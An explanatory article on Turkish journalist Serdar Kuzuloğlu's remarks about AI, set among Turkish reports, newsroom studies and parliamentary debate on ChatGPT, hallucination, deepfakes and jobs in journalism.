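# Serdar Kuzuloğlu on generative AI and ChatGPT in Turkish public debate

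## Kuzuloğlu and the arrival of ChatGPT in Turkey

M. Serdar Kuzuloğlu is a Turkish journalist, broadcaster and public speaker who entered journalism in 1995 and began explaining digital technology to general audiences around that time. Generative AI (in Turkish, *üretken yapay zekâ*) is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in existing material. It reached the Turkish public mainly through ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. In *Geleceğin İletişiminde Yapay Zekâ Sohbet Robotları*, Gazaz and Gazaz describe ChatGPT's public release on 30 November 2022 as a turning point. They argue that people had previously encountered AI only if they owned a device that contained it, but could now use it in their own lives and jobs.

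### Kuzuloğlu's career

Speaker Agency, a firm that books Kuzuloğlu for events, describes that career in an undated biography, *M. Serdar Kuzuloglu*. The text is promotional, so its superlatives deserve some caution, but the dates and employers are specific. Kuzuloğlu joined the founding team of the newspaper Posta in 1995 and edited its science and technology page until 1996. In 1997 Kuzuloğlu joined the founding team of another newspaper, Radikal, and as its technology editor produced a page solely about the internet, "Sanal Alem" (roughly, "Virtual World"), which became a separate supplement in 1998. Kuzuloğlu also wrote for computer magazines, including PC Magazine, PC World and Computerworld.

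Kuzuloğlu presented "Radyo Kozmos" on Radio 92.3 in 2002 and revived it in 2004. According to Speaker Agency, it was the first Turkish podcast, and in 2005 the Informatics Association of Turkey named it the best technology radio programme. He also had two programmes on specialist television channels, "Technosohbet" in 2004 and "Bilişime Yön Verenler" (about IT industry leaders) in 2007. When the agency wrote his biography, he had a weekly column on world trends in Radikal and presented "Sosyal Medya", a programme about social media, on the state broadcaster TRT.

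Kuzuloğlu has also worked in the industry that technology journalists cover. The biography credits Kuzuloğlu with setting up the websites of the publications Radikal, Fanatik and Finansal Forum. In 2007 Kuzuloğlu became director of new-generation services at Doğan TV Holding, responsible for digital content at channels such as Kanal D and Star, and in 2008 founded a content agency, MYK Medya. On 26 August 2009 Kuzuloğlu launched a Turkish Pirate Party movement, which shares its name with counterparts abroad that campaign for looser copyright and a freer internet. Kuzuloğlu also co-founded a certificate programme in new media at Kadir Has University and has consulted on digital strategy.

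Companies are a large part of Kuzuloğlu's audience. Speaker Agency offers eleven of his talks, one of them about AI. The others cover cybersecurity, factory automation, retail, cars, health, finance, smart homes, food and tourism, and usually discuss what a change means for customers and brands. These topics fit a generalist who follows technology's effects on daily life and business, rather than someone who builds or tests AI models.

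### How a language model produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained to continue text and then tuned to answer requests. Within a year of the launch, *Üretken Yapay Zekâ Çağı ve ChatGPT* (Ünal, 2023) gave Turkish readers a good step-by-step account of how it works in Bilim ve Teknik, the popular science magazine of the state research council TÜBİTAK.

Ünal, a specialist in AI modelling and finance, begins by using photographs of cats and dogs to distinguish two kinds of model. To sort millions of mixed photographs, a person labels some of them, and a "discriminative" model learns from the labels which features, such as ears and noses, separate the two animals. A "generative" model can produce a picture of a dog that never existed. It takes in dog photographs without labels, learns how the data are distributed, and outputs a new image that fits the distribution.

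Text generation follows the same idea, one word at a time. Older programs, called N-gram models, counted how often words occurred together and could not keep long passages coherent. Later neural networks stayed coherent for longer. The design behind ChatGPT, the transformer, dates from 2017 and uses a mechanism called attention, which calculates how much each earlier word should count in predicting the next one. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".

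Training has three stages. In the first, OpenAI gathered web pages, e-books and scientific articles, about 45 terabytes by Ünal's figure, and trained a model to predict the next word. The article uses the patriotic maxim "Vatanını en çok seven görevini en iyi yapandır" ("whoever loves their country most is whoever does their duty best") as an example. Given everything up to the second "en" ("most"), the model adds "iyi", and then "yapandır". At each step it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, adds one of the likelier ones to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step. During training, a program compares each prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that word slightly more probable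 next time. Ünal says that GPT-3.5, one of the two models behind ChatGPT in 2023, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had published no figure for the other, GPT-4, and Ünal cites expert guesses ranging from 1 trillion to 100 trillion.

After this first stage, a model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering requests. Given "How would you explain space to a ten-year-old?", it may well continue with another similar question. So in the second stage, people write suitable answers to many such requests, and the developers train the model further on the requests and answers.

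The third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses human preferences to train the model. The model writes several answers to one request, and people rank them from best to worst. The developers use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The main model then answers a new request, such as "Why is the sky blue?", and the reward model scores the reply. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the main model towards higher scores.

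None of these stages requires the model to look up a claim. The first rewards likely wording. The third rewards answers that people preferred, and someone who does not know the subject may well prefer a wrong one. This often does no harm, because true statements about well-known subjects recur in the training text and are therefore also the likely ones. The training text contains little about obscure subjects, but the model still has to produce a next word, so it can combine a plausible author with a plausible title and cite a book that does not exist.

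A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Ünal's examples include the unwritten book and an accusation against someone over an event that never happened. Ünal advises readers to check what ChatGPT tells them, and adds that the model may have absorbed racist and sexist prejudice from its sources. The article describes the model's training well but never connects it to this warning. Readers would then see that good grammar and a confident tone are no evidence of accuracy, since the training produces both whether or not the content is true.

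A deepfake is synthetic or altered video, image or sound that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Unlike a hallucination, which can occur without anyone intending it, a deepfake is usually made for a purpose. Ünal warns that one can be made of anyone, given enough pictures and recordings of them, and sees a danger in the use of deepfakes to steer public opinion. Elsewhere in the article, Ünal cites a song that imitated the musicians Drake and The Weeknd, also a deepfake by the definition above, as a sign of how striking the technology's effects can be. The song drew more than 15 million plays on TikTok.

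### Two Turkish explanations from 2023

ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million in its second month, and Turkish institutions hurried to explain it. STM ThinkTech, the think tank of the defence company STM, described an exciting new generation of AI that people who produce routine content found very efficient. It also reported that professionals who make their living from content and intellectual property, and the bodies representing them, objected that such tools broke the law and professional ethics. Koç (2023) wrote in the education magazine article *Kapsamlı Dil Modelleri ve Eğitime Etkileri* that ChatGPT had surprised almost all teachers, and expected both more problems and more creative uses in schools as the software improved.

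In an article from September 2023, Ünal welcomes readers to an age in which the line between human and machine is blurring, and goes through what ChatGPT can do: converse, translate, summarise, correct spelling, write and explain code, compose poems and plays, and solve simple mathematical problems. That last item dates the piece, as does the description of Google's Bard as ChatGPT's toughest rival. Ünal also reports good results in the American bar exam, a British accountancy exam and some medical exams. The drawbacks get less space. Ünal mentions hallucination, bias and deepfakes, and says that the handover of some jobs to AI had already stopped being science fiction.

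A month later, TRAI, an initiative that promotes AI in Turkish business, published its *Üretken Yapay Zekâ Raporu* (2023). In the foreword, TRAI's founder, Halil Aksu, argues that language is perhaps the most important foundation of civilisation and that computers also run on languages, so a machine that commands language will affect everything from letters and news to textbooks, films and games. Aksu writes that with ChatGPT's release "nothing will be as before", and that generative AI is out of Pandora's box and there is no way back.

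Aksu argues that this will turn out well because people shied away from many earlier technologies, then got used to them and now cannot live without them. The argument is weaker than it sounds because it counts only the technologies people got used to and leaves out those that societies restricted or dropped. Pandora's box is also an odd image for an optimist, since in the myth it released evils into the world. Aksu does add that good results depend on responsible use and that people must take care to avoid disasters.

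The body of the report is less enthusiastic than its foreword. TRAI defines hallucination as a tendency to produce nonsense or errors that fit neither reality nor logic. This is broader than the definition above because it covers bad reasoning as well as false facts. The report also lists several risks that Ünal leaves out: reliance on low-paid contract workers to label training data, gaps in copyright and privacy law, interference in democratic processes, and heavy use of electricity and water.

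TRAI also surveyed companies in sectors from finance to cement about their plans. Almost two thirds said they already used generative AI, and another 32% expected to start within a year or two. Only 16% called it an important part of their strategy, while 58% saw it as a supporting tool, and 42% expected it to add little or nothing noticeable to their growth. TRAI remarks that belief in the technology was lower than expected, but concludes a few paragraphs later that companies see it as an important engine of growth, which fewer than half of the respondents can have said.

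The sample is also small. The percentages in the charts are multiples of one thirty-first, which suggests that 31 companies responded, so the 16% would be five firms. Companies that answer an AI initiative's questionnaire are probably keener on AI than most, which makes their caution more significant and the two-thirds figure less so.

The interviews printed with the survey explain some of that reserve. The mobile operator Turkcell told TRAI that hallucinations made large companies wary of letting customers use language models directly, and complained of high costs and of requests that could take 30 seconds. Another firm got different results from the same data and prompt. This is expected, because language models choose among likely words partly at random, but it is a nuisance in a business process. At the bank Yapı Kredi, data protection law kept customer data out of the system and limited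 what the bank could do with the system.

TRAI counted no more than ten start-ups in Turkey focused on generative AI. It also reported that BİLGEM, a TÜBİTAK research centre, had begun work on a Turkish language model meant to reflect the country's moral values and culture, with first uses planned in the courts.

Ünal wrote for curious readers, while TRAI told companies that anyone hoping to lead a sector in five years needed a strategy immediately. Their main point was the same: resisting the technology is useless, and it is sensible to learn to use and steer it. Both also took their forecasts from abroad. Ünal cites the American research firm Gartner, which expected AI to write 30% of large companies' marketing messages by 2025 and to make more than 90% of at least one blockbuster film by 2030. TRAI cites the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated a gain to the world economy of $2.6 trillion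 to $4.4 trillion a year. Neither gives a comparable estimate for Turkey, so the 31 companies and the interviews are the most local evidence in either text.

In November 2024, Bilim ve Teknik turned to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In *Yapay Genel Zekânın Potansiyel Etkileri*, Birer (2024) suggested that such systems might force a rethinking of education, skills and work, and might affect the human capacity for original and innovative thought. Ünal had recommended ChatGPT in the same magazine fourteen months earlier as the perfect partner for stretching that capacity.

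## What Kuzuloğlu has said about generative AI

Two secondhand texts give some idea of what Kuzuloğlu thinks about AI: a long quotation in another writer's column from October 2026, and Speaker Agency's description of Kuzuloğlu's AI talk for companies. Neither mentions ChatGPT or treats generative AI as a separate subject, so they are better evidence of a general attitude to AI than of a view on chatbots.

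### The quotation in Medyaloji

The quotation appears in *Teknoloji, insanın doğaya başkaldırısıdır* ("Technology is humanity's rebellion against nature"), a column by Halef R. Vayis published on the media news site Medyaloji on 15 October 2026. Vayis introduces Kuzuloğlu as someone who knows the technology world well and passes on a selection of his remarks. He doesn't say when or on what occasion Kuzuloğlu made them, and they may come from a talk, an interview or several different places.

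Kuzuloğlu says that people want to create, rule and control, and that they demand that conditions adapt to them instead of adapting to conditions. Discussing phones, apps and notifications, he says the brain cannot work as fast as a device or do several things at once, so attention wanders. He expects AI applications to make decisions that people should make themselves, and to give them only the result. Navigation software already decides which road to take, he says, and software will soon also decide what people should buy and eat. He adds that people heard technology would save them time and give them more leisure, but they fill that time with more technology, chasing likes or repeatedly looking at their own profiles.

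All of this is in italics, which mark the quotation. A bracketed remark that the process has already begun is in ordinary type, so it is probably Vayis's own. Vayis also wrote the conclusion that people must not let algorithms take away their free will. Kuzuloğlu predicts that software will choose for people and seems to regret it, but in the quoted passage he does not call on people to resist or mention free will.

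The remarks may be much older than the column. The passage mentions navigation apps, notifications and likes, which were all familiar well before November 2022, and nothing in it involves a machine that writes or draws. Someone speaking in late 2026 about AI that decides for people would probably have mentioned a chatbot.

### Letting software choose

Kuzuloğlu's main claim about AI is that people will lose both the decision and the weighing of options that comes before it. For example, a navigation app estimates the travel time on several routes and usually recommends the fastest. Someone planning the same journey on a paper map would have to compare distance, tolls and perhaps scenery. A driver who follows the app may never learn that a much prettier road would have taken two minutes longer.

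Choosing a route is a mild case, though. The driver still picks the destination, most drivers want roughly the same thing from a route, and a bad route often makes them late. Food and shopping are harder cases. People differ in how much they care about price, health and taste, so a program that recommends dinner has to weight each of these. Someone who sees only the recommendation cannot tell what the weights were or whether a restaurant paid for its place. A poor recommendation is also hard to notice, because the diner doesn't try the alternatives. The step from routes to purchases is therefore bigger than Kuzuloğlu makes it sound, and his worry is better founded for purchases than for routes.

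People have always handed decisions to others. They follow a doctor's advice without understanding all the reasons for it, and ask friends which film to see. This frees time for choices they care about more, and letting an app pick the route can be a sensible use of freedom. Kuzuloğlu's prediction is alarming only if something else is also true, perhaps that people lose the skill to make those decisions themselves again, or that a few companies end up choosing for millions of customers. Both are plausible, but Kuzuloğlu does not argue for either in the passage that Vayis quotes.

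The prediction fits chatbots less well than it fits navigation. Someone who asks ChatGPT which phone to buy can state a budget, ask for reasons and dispute the answer, so they get more than a bare result. A stronger argument about generative AI than the column's would be that ChatGPT's reasons can be persuasive without being accurate, so a buyer who reads them may feel they have weighed the matter carefully when they have checked nothing.

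It is also unclear how Kuzuloğlu connects AI to wandering attention. Between the two subjects, he says roughly that "this" is the problem people will get used to overcoming in the coming period. If "this" means distraction, AI is a remedy with a drawback, because overloaded people get relief by giving up some of their choices. If "this" refers to what follows, the problem is AI that chooses for people. The second reading better fits the tone and the opening remarks, because people who built technology to gain control would then be losing some of that control. Vayis may have cut the sentences that would settle the question.

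### Saved time

In the quotation, Kuzuloğlu disputes only the promise of more leisure, and the complaint is about technology in general. It does not show that technology failed to save time. Someone who banks by phone in five minutes and then spends an hour on social media did have a free hour. Kuzuloğlu must mean that they spent it badly or did not really choose to spend it that way. The image of people chasing likes suggests a bit of both.

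The second version is more interesting, because the phone that saves the time also carries the notifications that compete for it. Whether it is right depends on whether people wish they had spent those hours differently, and Kuzuloğlu gives no evidence on this. The argument also needs changes before it applies to ChatGPT. An employee who drafts a report in half the usual time may be given a second report to write. In that case the employer gains the saved time, and social media is not the reason the employee loses it.

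### The talk for companies

Before ChatGPT existed, Kuzuloğlu was already explaining digital change to businesses. In 2021 he presented *İşin Özü Dijitalleşme* (roughly, "Digitalisation Is the Heart of the Matter"), a Vodafone Business Türkiye podcast that also carried advertising for the company. The five episodes from October to December covered connected devices, farming, 5G, retail and companies that were digital from the start. None of their titles mentions AI, so the titles don't help establish whether ChatGPT changed his mind.

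Speaker Agency promises that Kuzuloğlu's AI talk will take a realistic, business-focused look at the subject. The agency's description is undated, may not be in his own words, and consists mostly of questions. One of its few assertions is that people have debated AI under other names since ancient Greece, and that the fear of a being smarter than humans is nothing new. This is useful background, but the age of a fear has little bearing on whether it is justified now. The agency also says that algorithms today do many things human intelligence cannot handle, which is a reason to reconsider the old fear.

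The description also raises the question of what people will do for work once intelligence is plentiful and cheap. Employers pay people partly for knowledge and judgement, so if software supplies these for much less, pay or jobs in the same tasks should fall. But companies may want far more analysis when it costs less, and they will still need people for whatever the software does badly. Kuzuloğlu's talk covers the choice between AI that gives experts "superpowers" and AI that replaces them, as well as the possibilities in between. Speaker Agency does not say what he concludes.

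The outline of a different talk, on digital health, comes closest to an answer. Medicine recognises almost 15,000 diseases, and a growing population brings more patients, but a doctor's day still has only 24 hours. The outline therefore raises the possibility that AI will soon be an indispensable assistant to doctors and surgeons. This supports assistance over replacement because, as the agency notes, much of the world lacks even basic healthcare, so a doctor who works faster can treat more people. The argument is weaker for a copywriter whose clients already have all the text they want.

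The examples do not include journalism, the profession Kuzuloğlu knows best, though the same question arises there. *Yapay zekânın gazetecilik pratiklerine etkisi* (Koçak, 2026) found that journalists were cautious about AI's effect on jobs, its accuracy and its ethics.

In his talk on automation, Kuzuloğlu extends the question to office workers under the heading "Stains on the white collar". He also considers whether cheaper products and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) could together allow a new way of life. His AI talk has a similar item on whether work done only to earn money could end. This hopeful version depends on the basic income, because lower prices do little for someone who has lost their whole income, and automation does not by itself give that person a share of what the machines produce.

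The agency presents the future of creative work as a choice between a golden age of creativity and a nightmare of "useless people", a phrase that recalls the historian Yuval Noah Harari's "useless class". Both could easily happen at once, because if anyone can produce a decent illustration in a minute, many more people will make pictures and fewer may be able to make a living from it. The talk also covers possible effects on fashion and art, but the description does not include Kuzuloğlu's predictions.

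The talk is closest to the Medyaloji quotation where it covers whether a world in which the centres of decision are no longer human is possible or makes sense, and whether companies will still be able to speak of customers and brands. This overlap makes it more likely that the remark Vayis quoted reflects a settled interest of Kuzuloğlu's and not a passing thought. For companies, the prediction is a commercial problem. If software picks the washing powder, the manufacturer has to get the software to choose its brand, and an advertisement aimed at the person who does the washing may be wasted.

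Another item is whether the human mind can cope with AI-driven marketing. The quotation about the brain's limited speed and attention suggests that Kuzuloğlu would doubt it. If he is right, consumers need protection from techniques that some of the companies booking the talk will want to use. Speaker Agency promises to cover the implications for both brands and consumers, but does not mention that their interests may conflict.

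## What Turkish journalists and researchers report about generative AI

Several researchers have asked Kuzuloğlu's fellow Turkish journalists what they use generative AI for and how they expect it to affect their jobs. The samples are small and unrepresentative. The studies cover mid-2023 to mid-2025, when newsrooms went from discussing ChatGPT to using it routinely.

### Early expectations

The first answers, from June to December 2023, appear in *Yapay Zekâ ve Gazetecilik*, for which Kırık, Göksu and Yegen emailed questions to 17 people. Most worked at private and public news media such as Hürriyet, the state broadcaster TRT and the state-run news agency Anadolu. Two were officials, one of them the deputy head of the broadcasting regulator. The article gives everyone's name and job title, and people who answer on those terms are unlikely to criticise their employer.

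Most respondents expected ChatGPT to speed up routine news as long as editors checked the results. They also feared that it would lead to neglect of ethics, lower quality and job losses. Yunus Emre Kabaoğlu, who ran the website of the newspaper Milat, thought it could hurt search editors, who adapt stories to rank well on Google. Hüseyin Yılmaz of Anadolu Agency considered it valuable for data journalism but a problem in politics and foreign affairs. Two TRT editors expected fewer errors, which was optimistic because a model that corrects spelling can also make up facts. Kırık and colleagues found hardly any established use of ChatGPT in Turkish newsrooms, so these answers are forecasts and provide little evidence of its actual effects.

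A year later, independent news sites had begun to experiment. For *Incursion of Artificial Intelligence into News Production* (2025), Çenberli interviewed 24 journalists from such sites and five experts on media and the internet between July and October 2024. Only three of the 29 opposed using AI in journalism. The others liked it mainly for visuals and voiceovers, which kept the sites visible on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube without extra wages. Çenberli finds this paradoxical, because the same people worried about unemployment. It is less paradoxical if a site could never have afforded a voice artist, but a richer publisher can also use AI to save the wages of people it already employs.

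One freelancer hoped that automation would rescue journalism. The freelancer argued that no one can write 55 stories a day, so people who publish that many are copying and pasting, and that if machines did the copying, journalists could return to long investigations. This depends on employers spending the savings on reporting. There is reason to doubt they would, because the freelancer also described media bosses who see the job as copying and pay little more than the minimum wage for it.

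### Newsrooms in mid-2025

For *Türkiye’de Farklı Medya Kuruluşlarında Gazetecilerin Yapay Zekâ ile İlişkisi*, Ertuna (2025) surveyed 50 journalists in May and June 2025 and then interviewed seven senior managers from six organisations. Thirty-nine of the journalists said their organisation used AI, including eight who said it did so intensively, and two said they never used generative AI in their daily work. The main uses were translation, transcription, research and images, but 17 journalists used it to write news. Forty of the 48 who answered a question about workload said AI had reduced it.

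Ertuna sent the questionnaire through personal contacts and closed WhatsApp groups whose members vouch for one another, a sensible way to keep out people who aren't journalists. But most respondents worked for alternative media, and journalists interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the results can't be used to estimate a national rate of use.

Koçak interviewed 20 employees of a single news agency face to face in June 2025, and eight said they did not use AI in their journalism. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since one agency's staff are not much like a network of mostly alternative journalists. Some of the eight may also have used AI without admitting it. An agency employee in Ertuna's survey wrote that colleagues kept quiet about using AI because they feared criticism.

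The two groups were similarly wary of unsupervised AI. Sixteen of Koçak's 20 interviewees did not believe that news written by AI was impartial, mainly because people make the software. The other four did, and one argued that a machine has no feelings and is under no pressure. But the people who developed it or wrote its training text can be under pressure. The most common drawback, named by six interviewees, was that journalists cannot always spot the AI's mistakes. One reporter who used AI to transcribe recordings still had to listen to them again to fill the gaps, which used up some of the time saved.

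Few newsrooms seem to have turned this caution into rules. Of the 48 journalists who answered Ertuna's question about an ethics policy, 19 said their newsroom had none and 15 said nobody had told them of one. None of the seven managers described a written code. One wanted to write a guide but feared that new tools would soon make it outdated. That is a poor reason to have no guide, because a rule that an editor must read every AI-assisted text before publication would apply to any model. Another manager, at a newspaper critical of the government, already insisted on this.

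The same newspaper had put its editorial principles into seven or eight standing instructions for ChatGPT. Its web news manager said tidying up a provincial reporter's copy used to take an editor nearly half an hour and now took about five minutes. This is one of the few concrete estimates of time saved in these studies, though it comes from the person who runs the system and doesn't show whether accuracy suffered.

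### Jobs

About a third of Ertuna's respondents thought AI would take over some or all of their work. At Koçak's agency, ten people expected employment in the sector to shrink and nine did not. Three expected new kinds of work.

The experience of a pro-government media group is better evidence than these predictions, because the group had already cut a team. Its editorial coordinator told Ertuna that it had reduced its search editors from ten to six and retrained the other four as video editors and graphic designers who work with AI. The coordinator expected the team to shrink to three the following year, and wondered whether the company would still need four extra video editors. This is one manager's account, but it fits Kabaoğlu's 2023 warning about this job.

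Managers of alternative outlets were calmer. They said that original reporting protected their staff, and one compared their work to a Michelin-starred restaurant in a world of fast food. Ertuna concludes that a newsroom's professional standards, as well as its budget, shape how AI affects it. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The managers were describing their own outlets, and some of those outlets could not have afforded to automate much, so their restraint may not reflect their standards. One manager put the cost of a software developer at eight to ten editors' salaries.

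One case supports Ertuna, though. An opposition newspaper tried using AI to mass-produce search-friendly articles on topics like the benefits of apples. Its web coordinator thought the results were not bad, but not good enough to publish. The critical newspaper's web news manager claimed that some high-traffic sites let bots publish agency stories with no editor involved and kept these stories off the home page. That claim deserves some caution because it comes from one of those sites' competitors.

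### Who decides what people read

Çenberli argues that journalists think of AI as a way to produce news and have a blind spot about its power over distribution, where software selects which stories people see. Most interviewees treated biased algorithms and AI as separate subjects, and said they had never experienced censorship by AI. The interview questions listed in the article concern newsroom use, jobs, automation and quality, which may have led interviewees to focus on production.

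The underlying worry is well founded. Ertuna recounts that the news site Gazete Duvar had to close in 2025 after Google changed its algorithm, a bigger loss than any the interviewees attributed to ChatGPT. Still, the journalists had some reason to treat the subjects separately, since a system can rank stories without generating anything. The subjects overlap when a chatbot summarises the news, because it also selects whose reporting to include.

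One of Çenberli's experts expected that every New York Times reader would soon see a version tailored to their own interests. The head of one Turkish site, which already used AI to personalise its content and email bulletins, saw no threat in this. Publishers can use personalisation to keep readers. The harm is mostly to public debate, because people who see different front pages have fewer stories in common to argue about.

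### Pictures and voices

There is less Turkish evidence about artists and performers, but the newsroom studies give some idea of who loses work. Koçak's agency used AI most often to prepare and edit images and video. The pro-government group had paid large sums for stock photographs and found that AI could supply pictures far more cheaply, sometimes for nothing. These findings, and the voiceovers that Çenberli's interviewees wanted, suggest that some of the savings come from paying less to photographers, illustrators and voice artists outside the newsroom. Studies that interview only newsroom staff will mostly miss these people.

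A photojournalist at Koçak's agency was not worried, because the job depends on a good eye, quick reflexes and taste. That seems right for pictures of events, which someone has to attend, but it is less reassuring for the general pictures that accompany articles on health or the economy.

AI-generated images can also mislead. An editor at the pro-government group was writing about the climate crisis, could not find a photograph of Istanbul in a drought, and had AI generate an image instead. A reader who took it for a photograph would believe that the city had looked like that, even though the image would not count as a deepfake, which shows a person. Labels would help. The editor of one independent site told Ertuna that the site labels AI images and names the tool, and three of Koçak's interviewees wanted a label on everything made with AI.

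### Fact-checkers and deepfakes

In November 2023, fact-checkers and academics met in Istanbul for about three hours to discuss AI, and Koçer (2024) reports what they said in *Yapay Zeka ve Doğrulama*. Esra Özgür of the fact-checking organisation Teyit told the meeting that real footage from another time or place was still the most common false content during that year's election and earthquake. Among AI fakes, videos that made politicians appear to say things they had not said attracted the most attention.

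This makes sense, since an old video is free to reuse and looks real because it is. But the meeting produced no counts, and fact-checkers mainly see what people send them or what spreads widely. The finding is also three years old, and convincing videos have become much easier to make since then. Özgür's colleague Emre Saklıca already saw deepfakes spreading outside election periods, such as sports videos dubbed into other languages, and expected many more.

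The participants disagreed about remedies. Koray Kaplıca of the fact-checking site Doğruluk Payı wanted better detection tools and said their development was lagging. Ahmet Alphan Sabancı of NewsLabTurkey, an organisation that supports journalists, thought policing could not solve the problem and that people should first learn how AI works and where it fails. Ekrem Söyler of the fact-checking site Malumatfuruş favoured compulsory watermarks. Koçer mostly sides with Sabancı, treating AI literacy as the priority and regulation as important but secondary.

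Google Türkiye funded the project behind the meeting, and a focus on literacy suits technology companies because it leaves much of the work to users. The focus may still be justified, and Koçer also reports criticism of the companies, including Özgür's complaint that they fund programmes that mean nothing locally. But literacy has limits, because even someone who knows exactly how a model works may be unable to tell a good deepfake of a voice from a real one.

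AI can also help with fact-checking. For the 2023 election, Teyit built a system that picks out verifiable promises and claims from politicians' speeches. This is safer than asking a language model to judge whether the claims are true, because a fact-checker still investigates each one. But the system can miss claims, which then go unchecked.

According to TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), the minutes of the Turkish parliament, Buğra Ayan of the Presidency's Directorate of Communications said in April 2025 that its disinformation centre had four tools that help to judge whether content is AI-made. The tools offer only a first opinion and a specialist decides, he said, because the centre cannot risk even one mistake in a hundred. He gave no error rates. By contrast, ten of Koçak's interviewees thought that AI itself should prevent disinformation.

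### Officials and the state news agency

Ayan was speaking to a parliamentary commission on AI, whose session on 30 April 2025 covered communication, art and culture. The artist Alp Doğu Eser spoke about AI's good and bad effects on art, and Sarper Danış, founder of the company Hype, spoke about advertising and marketing. Turkey had no law specific to AI, and the commission was meant to help prepare one.

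Ayan instead presented 14 of the directorate's own projects, one of which predicted how much staff would like a new dish in the canteen. Ayşe Böhürler, an MP for Kayseri, asked why the canteen needed such software, and Ayan answered that small stories add up to big ones. Böhürler objected that the commission wanted proposals for legislation. Ayan replied that he found the example meaningful.

The directorate was converting 172 of its books, about 45,000 pages, into a form that language models can easily take in, and this project deserved more questions than it got. Ayan explained that the more material a state supplies to such models, the more its arguments appear in their answers, and he called the aim "information superiority". Çenberli thinks journalists overlook this kind of influence over what people read. Any government or company is free to publish material for machines to read, but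 someone who asks a chatbot about Turkey may not realise that the answer repeats an official position.

Oğuz Enis Peru, Anadolu Agency's deputy general manager, asked for a shared pool of Turkish-language data, so that institutions would not each pay to build their own. He also wanted support for Turkish language models and a law to protect people who produce content. The data pool and the law can conflict, since a large pool of good Turkish text would have to include work by the writers the law is supposed to protect. Peru also said that the agency allows only people to approve stories for publication and that it wrote an ethics guide in December 2023. At least one large Turkish newsroom therefore had a written guide well before Ertuna's survey, though the guide does not show what staff do in practice.

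In September 2026 the agency's head, Serdar Karagöz, argued that AI would change journalism entirely and that its control by immoral people was the greater danger. Intentions matter for deepfakes and propaganda, but less for hallucination, which can put a false story on an honest editor's website, or for the loss of search editors' jobs to cheaper software. The argument also does not settle who should judge the morals of those in control. That is a difficult question for a state-run agency in a country that, as Ertuna notes, Reporters Without Borders ranked 159th out of 180 for press freedom in 2025.
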